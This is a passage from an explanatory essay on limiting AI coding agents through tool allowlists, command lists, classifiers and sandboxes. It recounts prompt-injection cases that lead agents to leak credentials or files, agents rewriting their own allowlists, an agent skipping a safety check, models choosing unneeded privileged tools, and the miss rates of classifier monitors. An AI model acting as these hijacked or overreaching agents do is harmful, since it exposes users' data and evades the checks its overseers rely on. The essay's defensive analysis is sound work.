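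The experiment suggests that the model could do without the tools for searching and planning. It is weaker evidence about what an allowlist can limit, because the old list already included the tool that runs SQL. In both versions, what the agent could do to the company's data depended mainly on the permissions of that tool's database account.

A month later, Goyal (2026), in *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, reported a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Goyal runs Braintrust, which makes software for testing AI systems. In the test, agents had to answer questions about a collection of bug reports and proposed code changes, such as how many open reports mention security. One agent queried a database, another used a shell to search the same data stored as files, and a third had only tools for searching and reading files. The experiment names in Vercel's joint version of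 the article, also titled *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, indicate that all three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the initial results, the SQL agent answered every question correctly, the agent with simple file tools answered 63.0% correctly, and the shell agent answered 52.7% correctly. The shell agent wrote unusually sophisticated commands, but it cost more than six times as much as the SQL agent and took nine times as long.

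All these figures come from before the two companies found errors in the test. Some shell commands had timed out after ten seconds because of a performance problem with 68,000 files. The answer key had ambiguous or incorrect answers to five questions, and the software that loaded the data had a bug. Goyal writes that the gap "narrowed significantly" after repairs to the shell software and the answer key, but gives no new score for the shell agent. The 52.7% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how well a shell works for this job. The shell agent did not necessarily catch up, however, since Goyal still recommends SQL for structured data.

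In the end, the most reliable agent had both a shell and a database. It often ran a query and then searched the files to check the answer. These checks brought it to 100% accuracy consistently, but it used about twice as many tokens as the SQL agent, which occasionally made mistakes.

Goyal's test shows that a model with a shell doesn't do everything equally well. A general tool can make a task possible without making it easy, and the premise about finding the right program is a matter of degree. The difference between 53% and 100% is decisive for a developer who wants accurate answers. But a developer who wants to prevent an action gets little protection if the model finds a way to do it only half the time, particularly if it can try again.

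### When a weaker tool would do

The experiments so far have forced the model to use the general tool. In practice, most agents can choose between powerful and limited tools. A model that always chose the limited one would cause fewer accidents, even if the allowlist permitted much more.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this choice with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario has a task, three tools with lower privileges and three with higher ones. For example, a model asked what is on someone's calendar might choose between a tool that only reads the calendar and one that can also open the person's email and files. Each tool can complete the task by itself, so a model never needs to pick a stronger one. Two AI models had to agree that each tool was sufficient, and human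 reviewers then discarded any scenario in which a weaker tool fell short.

The model has up to five turns. When it uses a weaker tool, the simulation can return a temporary fault unrelated to privileges, such as a connection error. The model can then retry, switch to another weaker tool or move to a stronger one. The benchmark counts a scenario against the model if the model uses a stronger tool before trying every weaker one.

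Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The models were most likely to take administrator-level powers or skip an approval step, and least likely to affect more people or systems than the task required.

Temporary failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in 5 of the 544 scenarios. It used one in another 13 after trying one weaker tool, and in 35 more after trying two. A connection error doesn't mean the task needs a stronger tool, though some of these choices seem forgivable, since a person who had seen two tools fail might also try something different. Real tools often fail this way. If the shop's refund tool timed out twice, a model that also had an interpreter might well try to issue the refund with a program. ToolPrivBench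 doesn't test that exact choice, because its stronger tools are specific functions with extra privileges rather than interpreters.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of unnecessary privilege. One such method cut a small Qwen model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of unnecessary privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A second model's rate fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense because the requests themselves aren't harmful. A model that refuses harmful requests can still open someone's whole mailbox to look up a meeting. Telling models to prefer the weaker tool helped, but less once tools began to fail.

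Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. Qwen3-8B had chosen a more powerful tool than it needed in 64.9% of scenarios, and the training reduced this to 27.0% with little loss on general tests. This is a worthwhile reduction in accidents, but at 27.0% the stronger tools would still be a risk as long as they were on the allowlist.

### Coding scores and harmful reach

The coding scores of shell-only agents don't measure how dangerous a shell is. In the execute_code study, all three tool sets included a tool that could run arbitrary commands, and the harness turned off permission prompts and the agents' own sandboxes in every run. Only the way the agent did its work changed. The researchers didn't compare different levels of authority or ask the agents to do anything harmful.

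What a model can do with a shell depends on the shell's network access and permissions as well as the model's skill. Epoch AI runs its SWE-bench tests in an isolated environment without network access, so even a model that solved every task couldn't send a file to anyone outside it. Command A, the lowest-scoring model in the Vals AI table, solved 7.8% of the tasks with a shell. On a laptop, with the owner's permissions, it could still delete the owner's files, because that takes only one short command.

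Skill matters more for harms that take many steps, such as working out how an unfamiliar payment system stores its keys. A model that can find and fix a bug in a large project is probably better at this than one that can't. A bug-fixing test can't measure how much better, because it gives the model a legitimate task, a description of the problem and all the access it needs.

Goyal's agent with simple file tools had no general tool. It answered 63.0% of the questions in the flawed first version of the test, which is a poor result for a product. But it could only search and read files, so even a far more capable model would have had no way to change them.

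## Shells and lists of permitted commands

An agent with only a shell can do most of the work of an agent with specialised tools, so a developer who wants to limit a shell agent will often keep the shell and list the commands the agent may run. Suppose the shop's developer uses a programming agent to maintain the website. She lets it search for files, run the website's tests and check whether a server is responding, and the harness prompts her before running any other command.

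The support assistant's three tools are short programs that somebody at the shop could read, but these entries are patterns that the harness compares with a line of text. The shell processes that text before it has any effect.

### From a line of text to a running program

Suppose the agent wants to count the lines in the shop's order files and sends the shell this command:

`wc -l $ORDERS/*.csv > total.txt`

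The shell splits the line into words and operators, which are symbols with a special meaning. Some operators join several commands on one line. The shell then replaces parts of the text. It replaces `$ORDERS`, a variable (a name that stands for some stored text), with the name of a folder. The asterisk stands for any file name, so the shell replaces the word containing it with a list of every matching file. If a line contains one command inside another, the shell runs the inner command and puts its output into the line.

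The `>` makes the shell save the output in a file, `total.txt`. The shell creates this file, or empties it if it already exists, before the counting program starts. It then searches the folders listed in another variable, in order, for a program called `wc` and starts the first one it finds. The program receives the finished list of words and a set of environment variables, which are named settings it can read. The program's own code determines how the words are interpreted, and the program can start others without involving the shell.

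The harness has to decide before any of this happens. The text alone doesn't show which folder `$ORDERS` stands for, which files the asterisk will match or which program `wc` will run. In some commands, the name of a matching file can even act as an option that changes what the program does.

A harness can close part of this gap by parsing the line roughly as a shell would. Anthropic says Claude Code splits a line into its separate commands and requires separate permission for each. A deny rule blocks the whole line if it matches any command in it, including one nested inside another command. Claude Code also checks the file that a line would write to, and in its manual mode it prompts the user about any line that changes where the shell looks for programs. If it can't fully parse a line, it prompts the user instead of treating the line as read-only, and it also prompts for any line longer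 than 10,000 characters.

This works far better than checking how a line begins, but it takes continual work. In later versions, Anthropic added the check on files that a line reads from and another on a common utility that saves a copy of its input. The method also stops working once a program is running. A rule against reading a file covers Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognises, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic tells users that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

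### Entries that do more than their names suggest

The shop's developer wrote an allowlist, so the harness asks her about any command that isn't on it. It runs the three listed commands without asking, but all three can do more than she had in mind.

The standard file-search utility on Unix-like systems, `find`, can delete the files it finds, write to other files, or start another program for each match. Many ordinary utilities can start programs, and some exist only to do so, such as one that runs a command at regular intervals. Claude Code makes exceptions for some of these normal features. For example, a general permission for `find` doesn't cover uses that delete files, write to files or run programs.

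Such exceptions depend on the harness maker knowing what each utility can do, and users are responsible for judging other programs. For example, programmers often use tools that prepare a development environment and then run a given command inside it. Anthropic warns that a broad permission for such a tool covers any command that follows the tool's name, including one that deletes the project, and recommends a separate rule for each inner command. A broad permission for any other program that runs a command given as its argument has the same effect.

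The test command has a different weakness, since its effect can change while its text stays the same. In many projects, a file determines which programs the command starts. Permission to run the command therefore covers whatever the project's files contain at the time, and the agent can usually edit those files. If a user has told Claude Code not to ask again about a test command, the saved rule still applies after the files change.

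Build commands work in much the same way, and so do version-control hooks, which are small programs that run when somebody performs a certain action in a project. Claude Code therefore asks for permission before running a line that switches to another folder and then uses git (the most common version-control program), even if both steps look read-only.

Just opening a project has sometimes put users at risk. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, describes two flaws in Claude Code that Anthropic has since patched. One could run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust the project. The other let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic keys, before the user had confirmed trust. A list of permitted commands would have done little to prevent either, because the danger came from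 software treating the project's files as instructions.

The developer's last entry, the server check, can leak a secret even though it changes no files and sends almost nothing. A computer that contacts a server by name usually has to look up the server's numerical address first, and this request can reach a machine that belongs to the owner of the name. If the name contains a secret, that machine can receive it.

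Christodorescu and colleagues describe how this happened in Claude Code. An attacker hid instructions in a code file. When Claude Code read the file, it followed them, collecting secrets such as keys from the developer's machine and sending them out with a network command that triggers such a lookup. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but its allowlist mistakenly let this one run without approval. Anthropic wrote the list, so the people who made the mistake had already thought about which commands could leak data.

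Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as a failure of least privilege, because an agent doesn't need every shell command, with any arguments, at every moment. They suggest limiting network commands to sites that the user trusts or has approved. This is hard to do with rules that match a command's text. Anthropic calls rules that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". In its example, a rule meant to limit a download program to one website fails to match if an option comes before the address, if the address is in a variable, or if the request reaches the site through a redirect from another address. Such a mismatch causes an unnecessary prompt if the rule allows requests, but can let the request through if the rule denies them.

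Even reading a file can use the network. On Windows, a file's path can name another computer, and looking up the path can send the user's Windows credentials to that computer. Claude Code now prompts the user before running a read-only command with such a path.

### Lists and settings within the agent's reach

Programming agents often keep their list of permitted commands in a settings file on the machine they run on. Sourcegraph's programming agent, Amp, could rewrite its own list. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that injected text could make it do this, or make it add an attacker's server to its configuration. Either change led to unauthorised code running on the developer's machine.

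The harness could have applied the list perfectly and still failed, because by then the list permitted the attacker's command. Security engineers say that the parts of a system that enforce rules must be tamper-resistant. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend that the agent be unable to change security settings and that a person approve any update to them. Some agents now work roughly this way. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, the agent in the Cursor code editor can change a project's files without approval, but needs approval to change its configuration files. The protection has to cover the shell as well as the editing tool.

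An attacker can also change how a permitted command behaves without changing the list. NIST's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, a January 2026 entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how this was possible in Cursor. Users could let its agent run commands on an allowlist automatically. But Cursor also ran certain built-in shell commands, which the shell carries out without starting a program, even if they weren't on the list. An attacker could use injected text to make the agent run these commands and change environment variables that influence trusted commands.

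In the notation for reachable effects, the result of a permitted call depends on the state *s* in which it runs. The user approved the command assuming its normal settings, but the attacker could change *s* first. A built-in that only changes a setting is easy to overlook, perhaps because it looks harmless by itself.

The entry gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 (high), and Cursor fixed it in version 2.3. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which recorded no exploitation at the time but rated the possible technical impact as "total". Claude Code's matching rules address part of the same problem. If a line starts by setting variables, an allow rule still applies only if they are all among the few that Anthropic considers safe. A deny rule applies whatever the line sets first.

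### What 1,709 denylists leave out

Denylists, by contrast, fail because they omit commands. Chen and Lin tested how common such omissions are in the lists people use for programming agents.

Denylists come without a statement of purpose, so Chen and Lin inferred each list's purpose from its rules. They considered all the commands, complete with arguments, that perform a given operation on a given computer, such as displaying the contents of a certain file. If a list blocks at least one of these commands, the study assumes that its writer meant to block the operation, and if it blocks none, that the writer wasn't concerned with it. A list meant to block the operation fails if it misses even one of the commands. The failure rate for an operation is the share of lists that fail among those meant to block it.

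Chen and Lin built ShellSieve to find out what each command can do. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the documentation for the commands on a standard Linux installation and suggested ways each command, on its own, might perform one of seven file operations. ShellSieve then ran each suggestion in a sandbox and examined the result. To test whether a command could read a file, for example, it put a unique marker in the file and checked whether the marker appeared in the output. If the test failed, the model received the error and could revise its suggestion up to five times.

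The sandbox matters because language models often invent options that don't exist. A false suggestion would have failed the test, so the missing commands that Chen and Lin report work as described. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, which suggests that an attacker who knew what was on a list could search it for gaps cheaply. Many of these lists are in public repositories, where an attacker could read them.

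The study covered 1,709 denylists from GitHub, with 13,332 rules. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for an open-source agent called OpenCode and 136 for Codex. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to block what they were apparently written to block. The table gives the average number of commands a list would need to add.

| Operation | Average number of missing commands |
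| --- | --- |
| Reading a file | 217 |
| Creating a file | 98 |
| Writing to a file | 97 |
| Deleting a file | 54 |
| Copying a file | 39 |
| Changing a file's owner or group | 11 |
| Changing a file's permissions | 3 |

The average list had about eight rules. Every list that tried to block reading files missed at least 200 commands, so the average number of missing commands doesn't come from a few careless writers. Closing every gap in the operations a list tried to block would have taken 180 more commands on average and 603 in the worst case. Installing new software could then open more gaps.

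Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the missing commands and consider two confirmed. The first is that the lists' writers don't know about these commands. Less popular commands were more likely to be missing, a pattern that was strong for reading, writing and creating files but nearly absent for deletion. The second is that writers deliberately leave out commands with several uses because blocking them would also block legitimate work. The median command that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one.

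I find the evidence for deliberate omission fairly weak. A command that can both read and delete files has two chances to get past a list, so it would get past more lists even if no writer had thought about it. Deliberate omission is still plausible, because a programming agent needs many of these versatile commands every day.

Chen and Lin reject a third explanation, that a command's ordinary purpose hides what else it can do. They found that 40.1% of commands whose short public summaries mention an operation could get past a denylist for that operation, compared with 5.7% of the others. This comparison doesn't rule out hidden abilities as a cause, because a command whose summary mentions reading files is naturally more likely to be able to read files.

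The study covers only file operations. Chen and Lin left out network access because testing it would have required simulated servers, so their results don't measure how well denylists stop an agent from sending data to a stranger. The number of missing commands is a lower bound, since the model probably missed some. Most of the projects in the sample are also obscure. Only 11 of the lists came from projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. Those 11 lists had the lowest failure rates for four of the seven operations, but they are too few to show that popular projects write better lists.

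A denylist that misses one command can still guard against mistakes. An agent that deletes files by accident will probably use the usual deletion command, which even a short denylist will block. Overreach is harder to stop with a denylist. Anthropic's examples of agents going too far include one that failed a safety check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. If the concern is hijacking, a list with one missing command should count as a failure, because an attacker needs only one gap.

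The study is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for allowlists, since checking a few permitted entries is much easier than searching a whole operating system for commands that a blocklist missed. But the entries a programming agent needs most, such as an interpreter or a test command, may permit almost everything.

### Why auto mode sets some permissions aside

Instead of asking the user for approval, Claude Code's auto mode has a second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, review risky actions before they run. Actions that the user's allow rules cover normally skip this review. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode ignores rules that permit any shell command, any script in a language such as Python, or a package manager's command for running project scripts.

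Suppose the shop's developer once got tired of approving a small Python script and allowed all Python commands. If her rule still applied in auto mode, the classifier would review minor actions that the rules didn't mention, but not the commands that Anthropic considers most capable of causing damage. A Python program could delete the whole project without review.

Narrower rules, such as one for a code formatter, still apply in auto mode. The broad rules take effect again when the user leaves it.

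Such broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people who actively used Claude Code in a terminal had written an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters that are "essentially equivalent in practice". It is unclear whether these two figures are percentages of all active terminal users or only of those with rules. If they refer to all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed any shell command.

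The classifier is meant to assess what an action would do rather than how the command looks. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it with a short command, the classifier is supposed to assess the script. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so those explanations can't sway its decision and text injected through a web page can't reach it directly.

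This second check can also fail. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

Claude Code also needs a list of programs to determine which rules to ignore, and Anthropic accepts that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Chen and Lin found an omission in the list and reported it to Anthropic.

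Cursor handles allowlisted commands differently in a similar mode. According to its *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on the allowlist run immediately, and only the others go to a sandbox or a classifier. If so, an allowlist entry for an interpreter would still let it run any program without the classifier checking it.

### Command lists as a convenience

Some makers of these agents respond to the criticism by saying that nobody should rely on command lists for security. In October 2025, Cursor told users that it did not consider its allowlist "to be a security control". By May 2026, it called the list "not a security guarantee". The current version of *Agent Security* describes all the ways of running commands without a prompt, including the allowlist, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Cursor recommends the allowlist for users who want predictable behaviour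 with a few trusted actions they repeat often.

On this view, a list exists to save clicks, and there is a good case for that. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 systems for running agents. The researchers found that people often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and accepting constant interruptions.

The interruptions may not achieve much either. Anthropic originally reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, which it attributes to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Its newer figure is 97%. Chen and Lin use the 93% figure to argue that asking the user is now almost the same as allowing the command, and that the denylist therefore provides most of the protection.

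A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, an attentive user would approve 97% of them, and Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may reject a plan because it is a bad way to do the job, so this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous command.

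In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them that it was about permissions. At some point in each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests.

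The testers worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, so they were probably more careless than people are at work. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was about to make auto mode the default for many users. But the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so people at work could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

Anthropic's data from actual use shows a similar pattern but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

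These figures strengthen the case for lists as a convenience. If a tired user would catch about one dangerous command in seven, approving a command in advance gives up little protection. It may even add some, because a user who doesn't have to approve every file search will have seen fewer requests by the time an important one arrives.

A list of permitted commands works only for entries with limited effects. A rule that permits an interpreter also removes the approval request that would have appeared before a destructive program ran. The rule removes much more protection when the command would otherwise go to a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands. This is why Anthropic ignores such rules in auto mode but applies them in manual mode.

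The makers sometimes make stronger claims for their lists. At the start of its documentation on permissions, Anthropic tells users they can "specify exactly what the agent is allowed to do and what it can't". The warning that a rule is not a security boundary comes much later on the same page. The flaw in Cursor's allowlist entered the vulnerability database with a high severity score, even though Cursor had already said that the list wasn't a security control. The score would be hard to justify if users relied on the list only to save clicks. In the forum version of *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor tells users who want "strict control" to use the allowlist and approve the remaining calls themselves. Their safety then depends on approval requests, which people tend to accept without reading.

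A course at UT Austin teaches students to separate what an agent can touch from when it must ask, in any permission system. A list of commands can be a reasonable way to decide when the agent must ask, but it is a poor way to limit what the agent can touch. Chen and Lin report that before Codex had rules for commands, it relied on the model's own decisions and a sandbox that restricted which files it could reach. Claude Code also offers a sandbox for its shell. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the user chooses the files and internet addresses that commands may reach, and the operating system applies those limits to each command and every program it starts, however the agent writes the command.

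## Code interpreters, sandboxes and lists of permitted addresses

A sandbox that the operating system enforces is most useful for code interpreters, where nearly every call runs a program that nobody has seen before.

### An interpreter as one line on the list

Anthropic offers developers a code interpreter that runs on its servers. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, a developer turns it on by adding an entry to the model's tools that contains only a version label and a fixed name. The interpreter lets the model run shell commands and create, view and edit files.

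If a customer of the online shop asks about two discount codes, the model writes a short Python file, runs it with a shell command and reads the result. If the program fails, the model can correct it and try again. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes the same loop in the company's product, where a model can keep rewriting its code until it runs. When the first attempts fail, the shop would have to inspect several programs to approve one calculation.

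A model can have a code interpreter that the developer never listed. Anthropic's current web search and page-fetching tools start one automatically so that the model can filter results with code before reading them.

Anthropic reduces the risk of letting a model run code by restricting the environment rather than the code itself. The programs run in a container, an isolated Linux system with one processor, 5 GiB of memory, a set of standard libraries and no internet connection. A program there can't issue a refund, because it has neither the shop's key nor a connection to the payment company. Its results go back to the model as text, or to the developer as files.

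However, the container may already hold files, because the developer can upload them and can reuse the container for later requests for up to 30 days. If the shop reused one container for all its customers, a program written for one customer could read files left over from another. Since code can use whatever its environment contains, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to keep separate environments for users who must not share data.

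### How the Claude Code sandbox works

A programming agent often works on the programmer's own computer, which also holds her email and passwords, so it needs a boundary inside that computer. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code's shell in *Beyond permission prompts* (20 October 2025). The boundary relies on existing components, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

Suppose the agent that maintains the shop's website runs a Python script that reads some order files, downloads a software package and saves a summary.

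To open a file, the script has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel checks the request against the sandbox's rules. By default, those rules allow writing only in the project's folder and its subfolders. The script can save its summary there but can't change a system program. The same rules apply whatever language the script is written in and however the command that started it was worded.

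The script also has to connect to the internet through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic. When the script tries to download the package, the proxy checks the host's name against the network allowlist. The list is empty at first, so Claude Code asks the developer whether to permit the new host. If she agrees, the proxy opens the connection.

Any program the script starts inherits both limits, so it can't reach anything the script couldn't. The sandbox is a monitor in Amer and colleagues' sense, and it comes close to complete mediation for shell commands. Anthropic says the boundary holds "regardless of what the model chose to run".

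An early sandbox for Codex on Windows shows why the operating system has to enforce network limits. OpenAI described the sandbox as experimental and said it cut off network access by changing settings that programs read and replacing common network tools with dummies. This stops programs that rely on those settings or tools, but a program with its own networking code can bypass both. OpenAI says the current Windows version, in its stronger mode, uses firewall rules and separate user accounts with few privileges.

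### Why both halves are necessary

Suppose the website agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file. If the sandbox limits file access but not the network, the agent could send the attacker everything it can read. If it limits the network but not file access, the agent could change a program or settings file that is later used outside the sandbox, where programs have the network access the agent lacked. Anthropic gives both reasons for limiting files and the network together. The second is easier to miss because saving a file seems unrelated to the network.

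In Claude Code, the sandbox's file restrictions apply mostly to writing. By default, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, and Anthropic notes that this includes the files where programmers keep cloud credentials and login keys. The user has to block those folders. Commands also inherit the session's environment variables, which often contain keys. With the default settings, only the list of permitted addresses keeps sandboxed code from sending these secrets out.

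A lot can depend on the list of permitted addresses. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect.

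Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped this, by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials out of reach. The default sandbox does only the first, and it lets the user approve requests to unlisted addresses. Here, that user is the employee who has just trusted the prompt. An organisation can remove this option with a setting that blocks all unlisted addresses.

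The project's own files are another gap, because the agent has to be able to change them. If hijacked code alters the website's test script, the sandbox allows it because the script is in the permitted folder. The developer may then run the tests herself, outside the sandbox and with all her permissions. Claude Code and Codex both protect some of the files where this is most dangerous. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing its settings, and Codex keeps its own configuration folder and the project's version history read-only. Neither can protect the ordinary code, since writing it is the agent's job, so a person still has to review that code before running it outside the sandbox.

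### What the 84% measures

Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented. Anthropic published it without saying how many users or sessions it covers, and its staff may not work like other programmers.

The prompts disappear because the sandbox has a mode that runs sandboxed commands without asking. The safety of this mode depends on where the user has set the sandbox's boundary. A command that deletes half the project stays inside the boundary, so it runs without a prompt, although Claude Code still asks before a deletion aimed at the home folder or critical system folders. The shell can also change a file without asking, even though Claude Code may ask before its editing tool changes the same file.

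There is still a good argument that fewer prompts make people safer, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as they received more requests. If the sandbox removes most of the routine prompts, users will be less tired when they review the rest. The remaining prompts are also more likely to matter, because many concern something outside the sandbox. The 84% figure is consistent with this benefit but doesn't demonstrate it.

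### What the sandboxed shell leaves outside

The boundary covers shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic says that Claude Code's built-in file tools, local Model Context Protocol servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points in a session) still run directly on the user's computer. Permission rules, rather than the boundary, govern the file tools and the page-fetching tool. If Claude controls the screen, it uses the real desktop.

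The sandbox covers the shell, not the whole agent, though a developer who sees that it is on could easily assume otherwise. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed shell is not enough for an agent that runs unattended. In that case, it recommends running the entire Claude Code process inside a boundary such as a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so that the file tools, hooks and local servers are inside too.

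Some commands also run outside the sandbox by design. A few common programs, including Docker, don't work in the sandbox, and the user can list them to run outside it. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox through the regular permission process. Anthropic says the retry needs the user's approval, but according to the same guide, the regular process prompts only for commands the user's rules don't already allow. If so, an old rule that permits all Python commands could let a Python program run outside the sandbox without asking the user. An organisation can turn off these retries.

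The sandbox may also fail to start, for example because a required package is missing. By default, Claude Code then shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. This is convenient for a programmer but wrong for a company that relies on the boundary. Anthropic provides a setting that makes Claude Code refuse to start instead.

### How Codex differs

OpenAI's Codex uses the same operating system features on macOS and Linux and also limits writing to the project's folder. The most important difference is that Codex starts with the network off, while Claude Code lets sandboxed commands use the internet through its proxy, one approved host at a time. OpenAI says Codex asks for approval before running a command that needs the network.

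If the user turns on the network, Codex gives commands unrestricted network access unless she also turns on a separate proxy with its own list of permitted hosts. With the proxy on, Codex blocks every outside host until she adds it to the list, and by default it also blocks connections to other machines on the local network.

Codex is also stricter when its sandbox can't enforce the chosen policy. OpenAI says that on macOS, Codex then refuses to run the command. But its limits are about as narrow in scope as Claude Code's. They cover commands on the user's machine, while connected apps, Model Context Protocol servers and browsers have their own controls.

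The cloud version of Codex works in two phases. First, a setup script installs the software the project needs, with full internet access and any secrets the developer has provided. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the developer allows internet access. By the time the model can read a malicious file, the container no longer holds those secrets and, by default, can't send data out. The developer still has to trust whatever the setup script installs, because that software runs with access to both the secrets and the internet.

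### A leak through a permitted address

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Its users often can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic relied on a strong boundary instead of approval requests. In the version that Anthropic described in May 2026, Claude's code ran in a virtual machine on the user's desktop. The code could use a folder that the user had chosen, but the rest of the disk was invisible to it, and the user's stored passwords stayed outside. (Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, according to Anthropic.)

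The network list was short, but it had to include the address of Anthropic's service for developers because Cowork couldn't work without it. Anyone can open an account with that service, and its Files API stores files in whichever account the request's key belongs to.

Security researchers reported leaks through this function in October 2025 and again in January 2026. The later report came from the security company PromptArmor and was relayed by Willison (2026) in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The attack used a file with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Once the file was in the user's folder, Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the list.

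Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated", but later in the same article calls its proxy "the piece that failed". Both statements make sense if the fault lay in the rule. The proxy correctly enforced a rule about destinations, but the user needed a rule about whose account received the files. An address identifies only the service, so identifying the account requires the key.

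A filter can also fail because its code is wrong. The network filter in Claude Code's sandbox has had defects that could let traffic past the list. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Anthropic fixed one on 26 November 2025 and that Anthropic says it fixed another on 31 March 2026, although the researcher who reported the second dates that fix to April. Fixing the code removes such defects, but even a filter without defects would have allowed the Cowork upload.

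Anthropic couldn't take its own address off the list, so it added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's service. The proxy passes on only requests that carry the session's own token, a temporary key that Cowork issued to that virtual machine. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, since that would be another way to reach an unlisted address.

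This check is on the user's computer because a request can be identified as coming from a Cowork session only at the virtual machine. Anthropic runs the service that receives the request, but its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An upload with the attacker's key looks like the attacker storing a file in his own account, which he is allowed to do.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so it presumably wouldn't survive if the agent gained full control of the machine's operating system. Anthropic says that two of the six main isolation mechanisms would, because something outside the machine enforces them. The repair does stop code with ordinary permissions from uploading to other people's accounts, but it doesn't limit what Claude does with the user's own account.

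### Every function behind the address

Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. After this case, it considers each entry a "capability grant" that lets an attacker use every function reachable through that address. InfoQ's July 2026 summary, *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*, highlights the same lesson.

A permitted address raises the same problem as a general tool. A developer who lists an address usually has one function in mind, such as downloading a package, but the entry permits everything else at that address, including functions that the service's owner adds later. A short list can therefore permit far more than a long one. For example, allowing one site where any stranger can open an account and store files creates more exposure than allowing ten sites that only publish documents.

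Package registries, the sites from which programmers download software components, are the most common example. A programming agent can hardly work without them, but they also accept uploads. PromptArmor points out that anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and that a hijacked agent could publish private data in the same way.

Code-hosting sites offer even more functions. GitHub, for example, stores projects, bug reports and comments for anyone who signs up. Anthropic warns that allowing an address as broad as GitHub's can let data leave the sandbox.

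An agent can also download harmful content from package registries and code hosts. A bug report or a package's instructions may contain text that hijacks the model, and a package may contain harmful code. The sandbox limits what that code can access, but the agent may copy some of it into the project that the developer later runs.

OpenAI's *Shell*, the guide to a shell that developers can add to their own products, advises listing only addresses "that attackers cannot use to receive exfiltrated data". That is the right test, but few useful addresses pass it. The guide's example permits GitHub and Python's main package registry. OpenAI's preset list for Codex's cloud version has 71 entries, including GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket, npm and the general addresses of Google and Microsoft. People who choose that preset are unlikely to have checked what a stranger can store at each address.

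OpenAI acknowledges that its rules for addresses don't determine whether a permitted destination is trustworthy.

### Narrower entries

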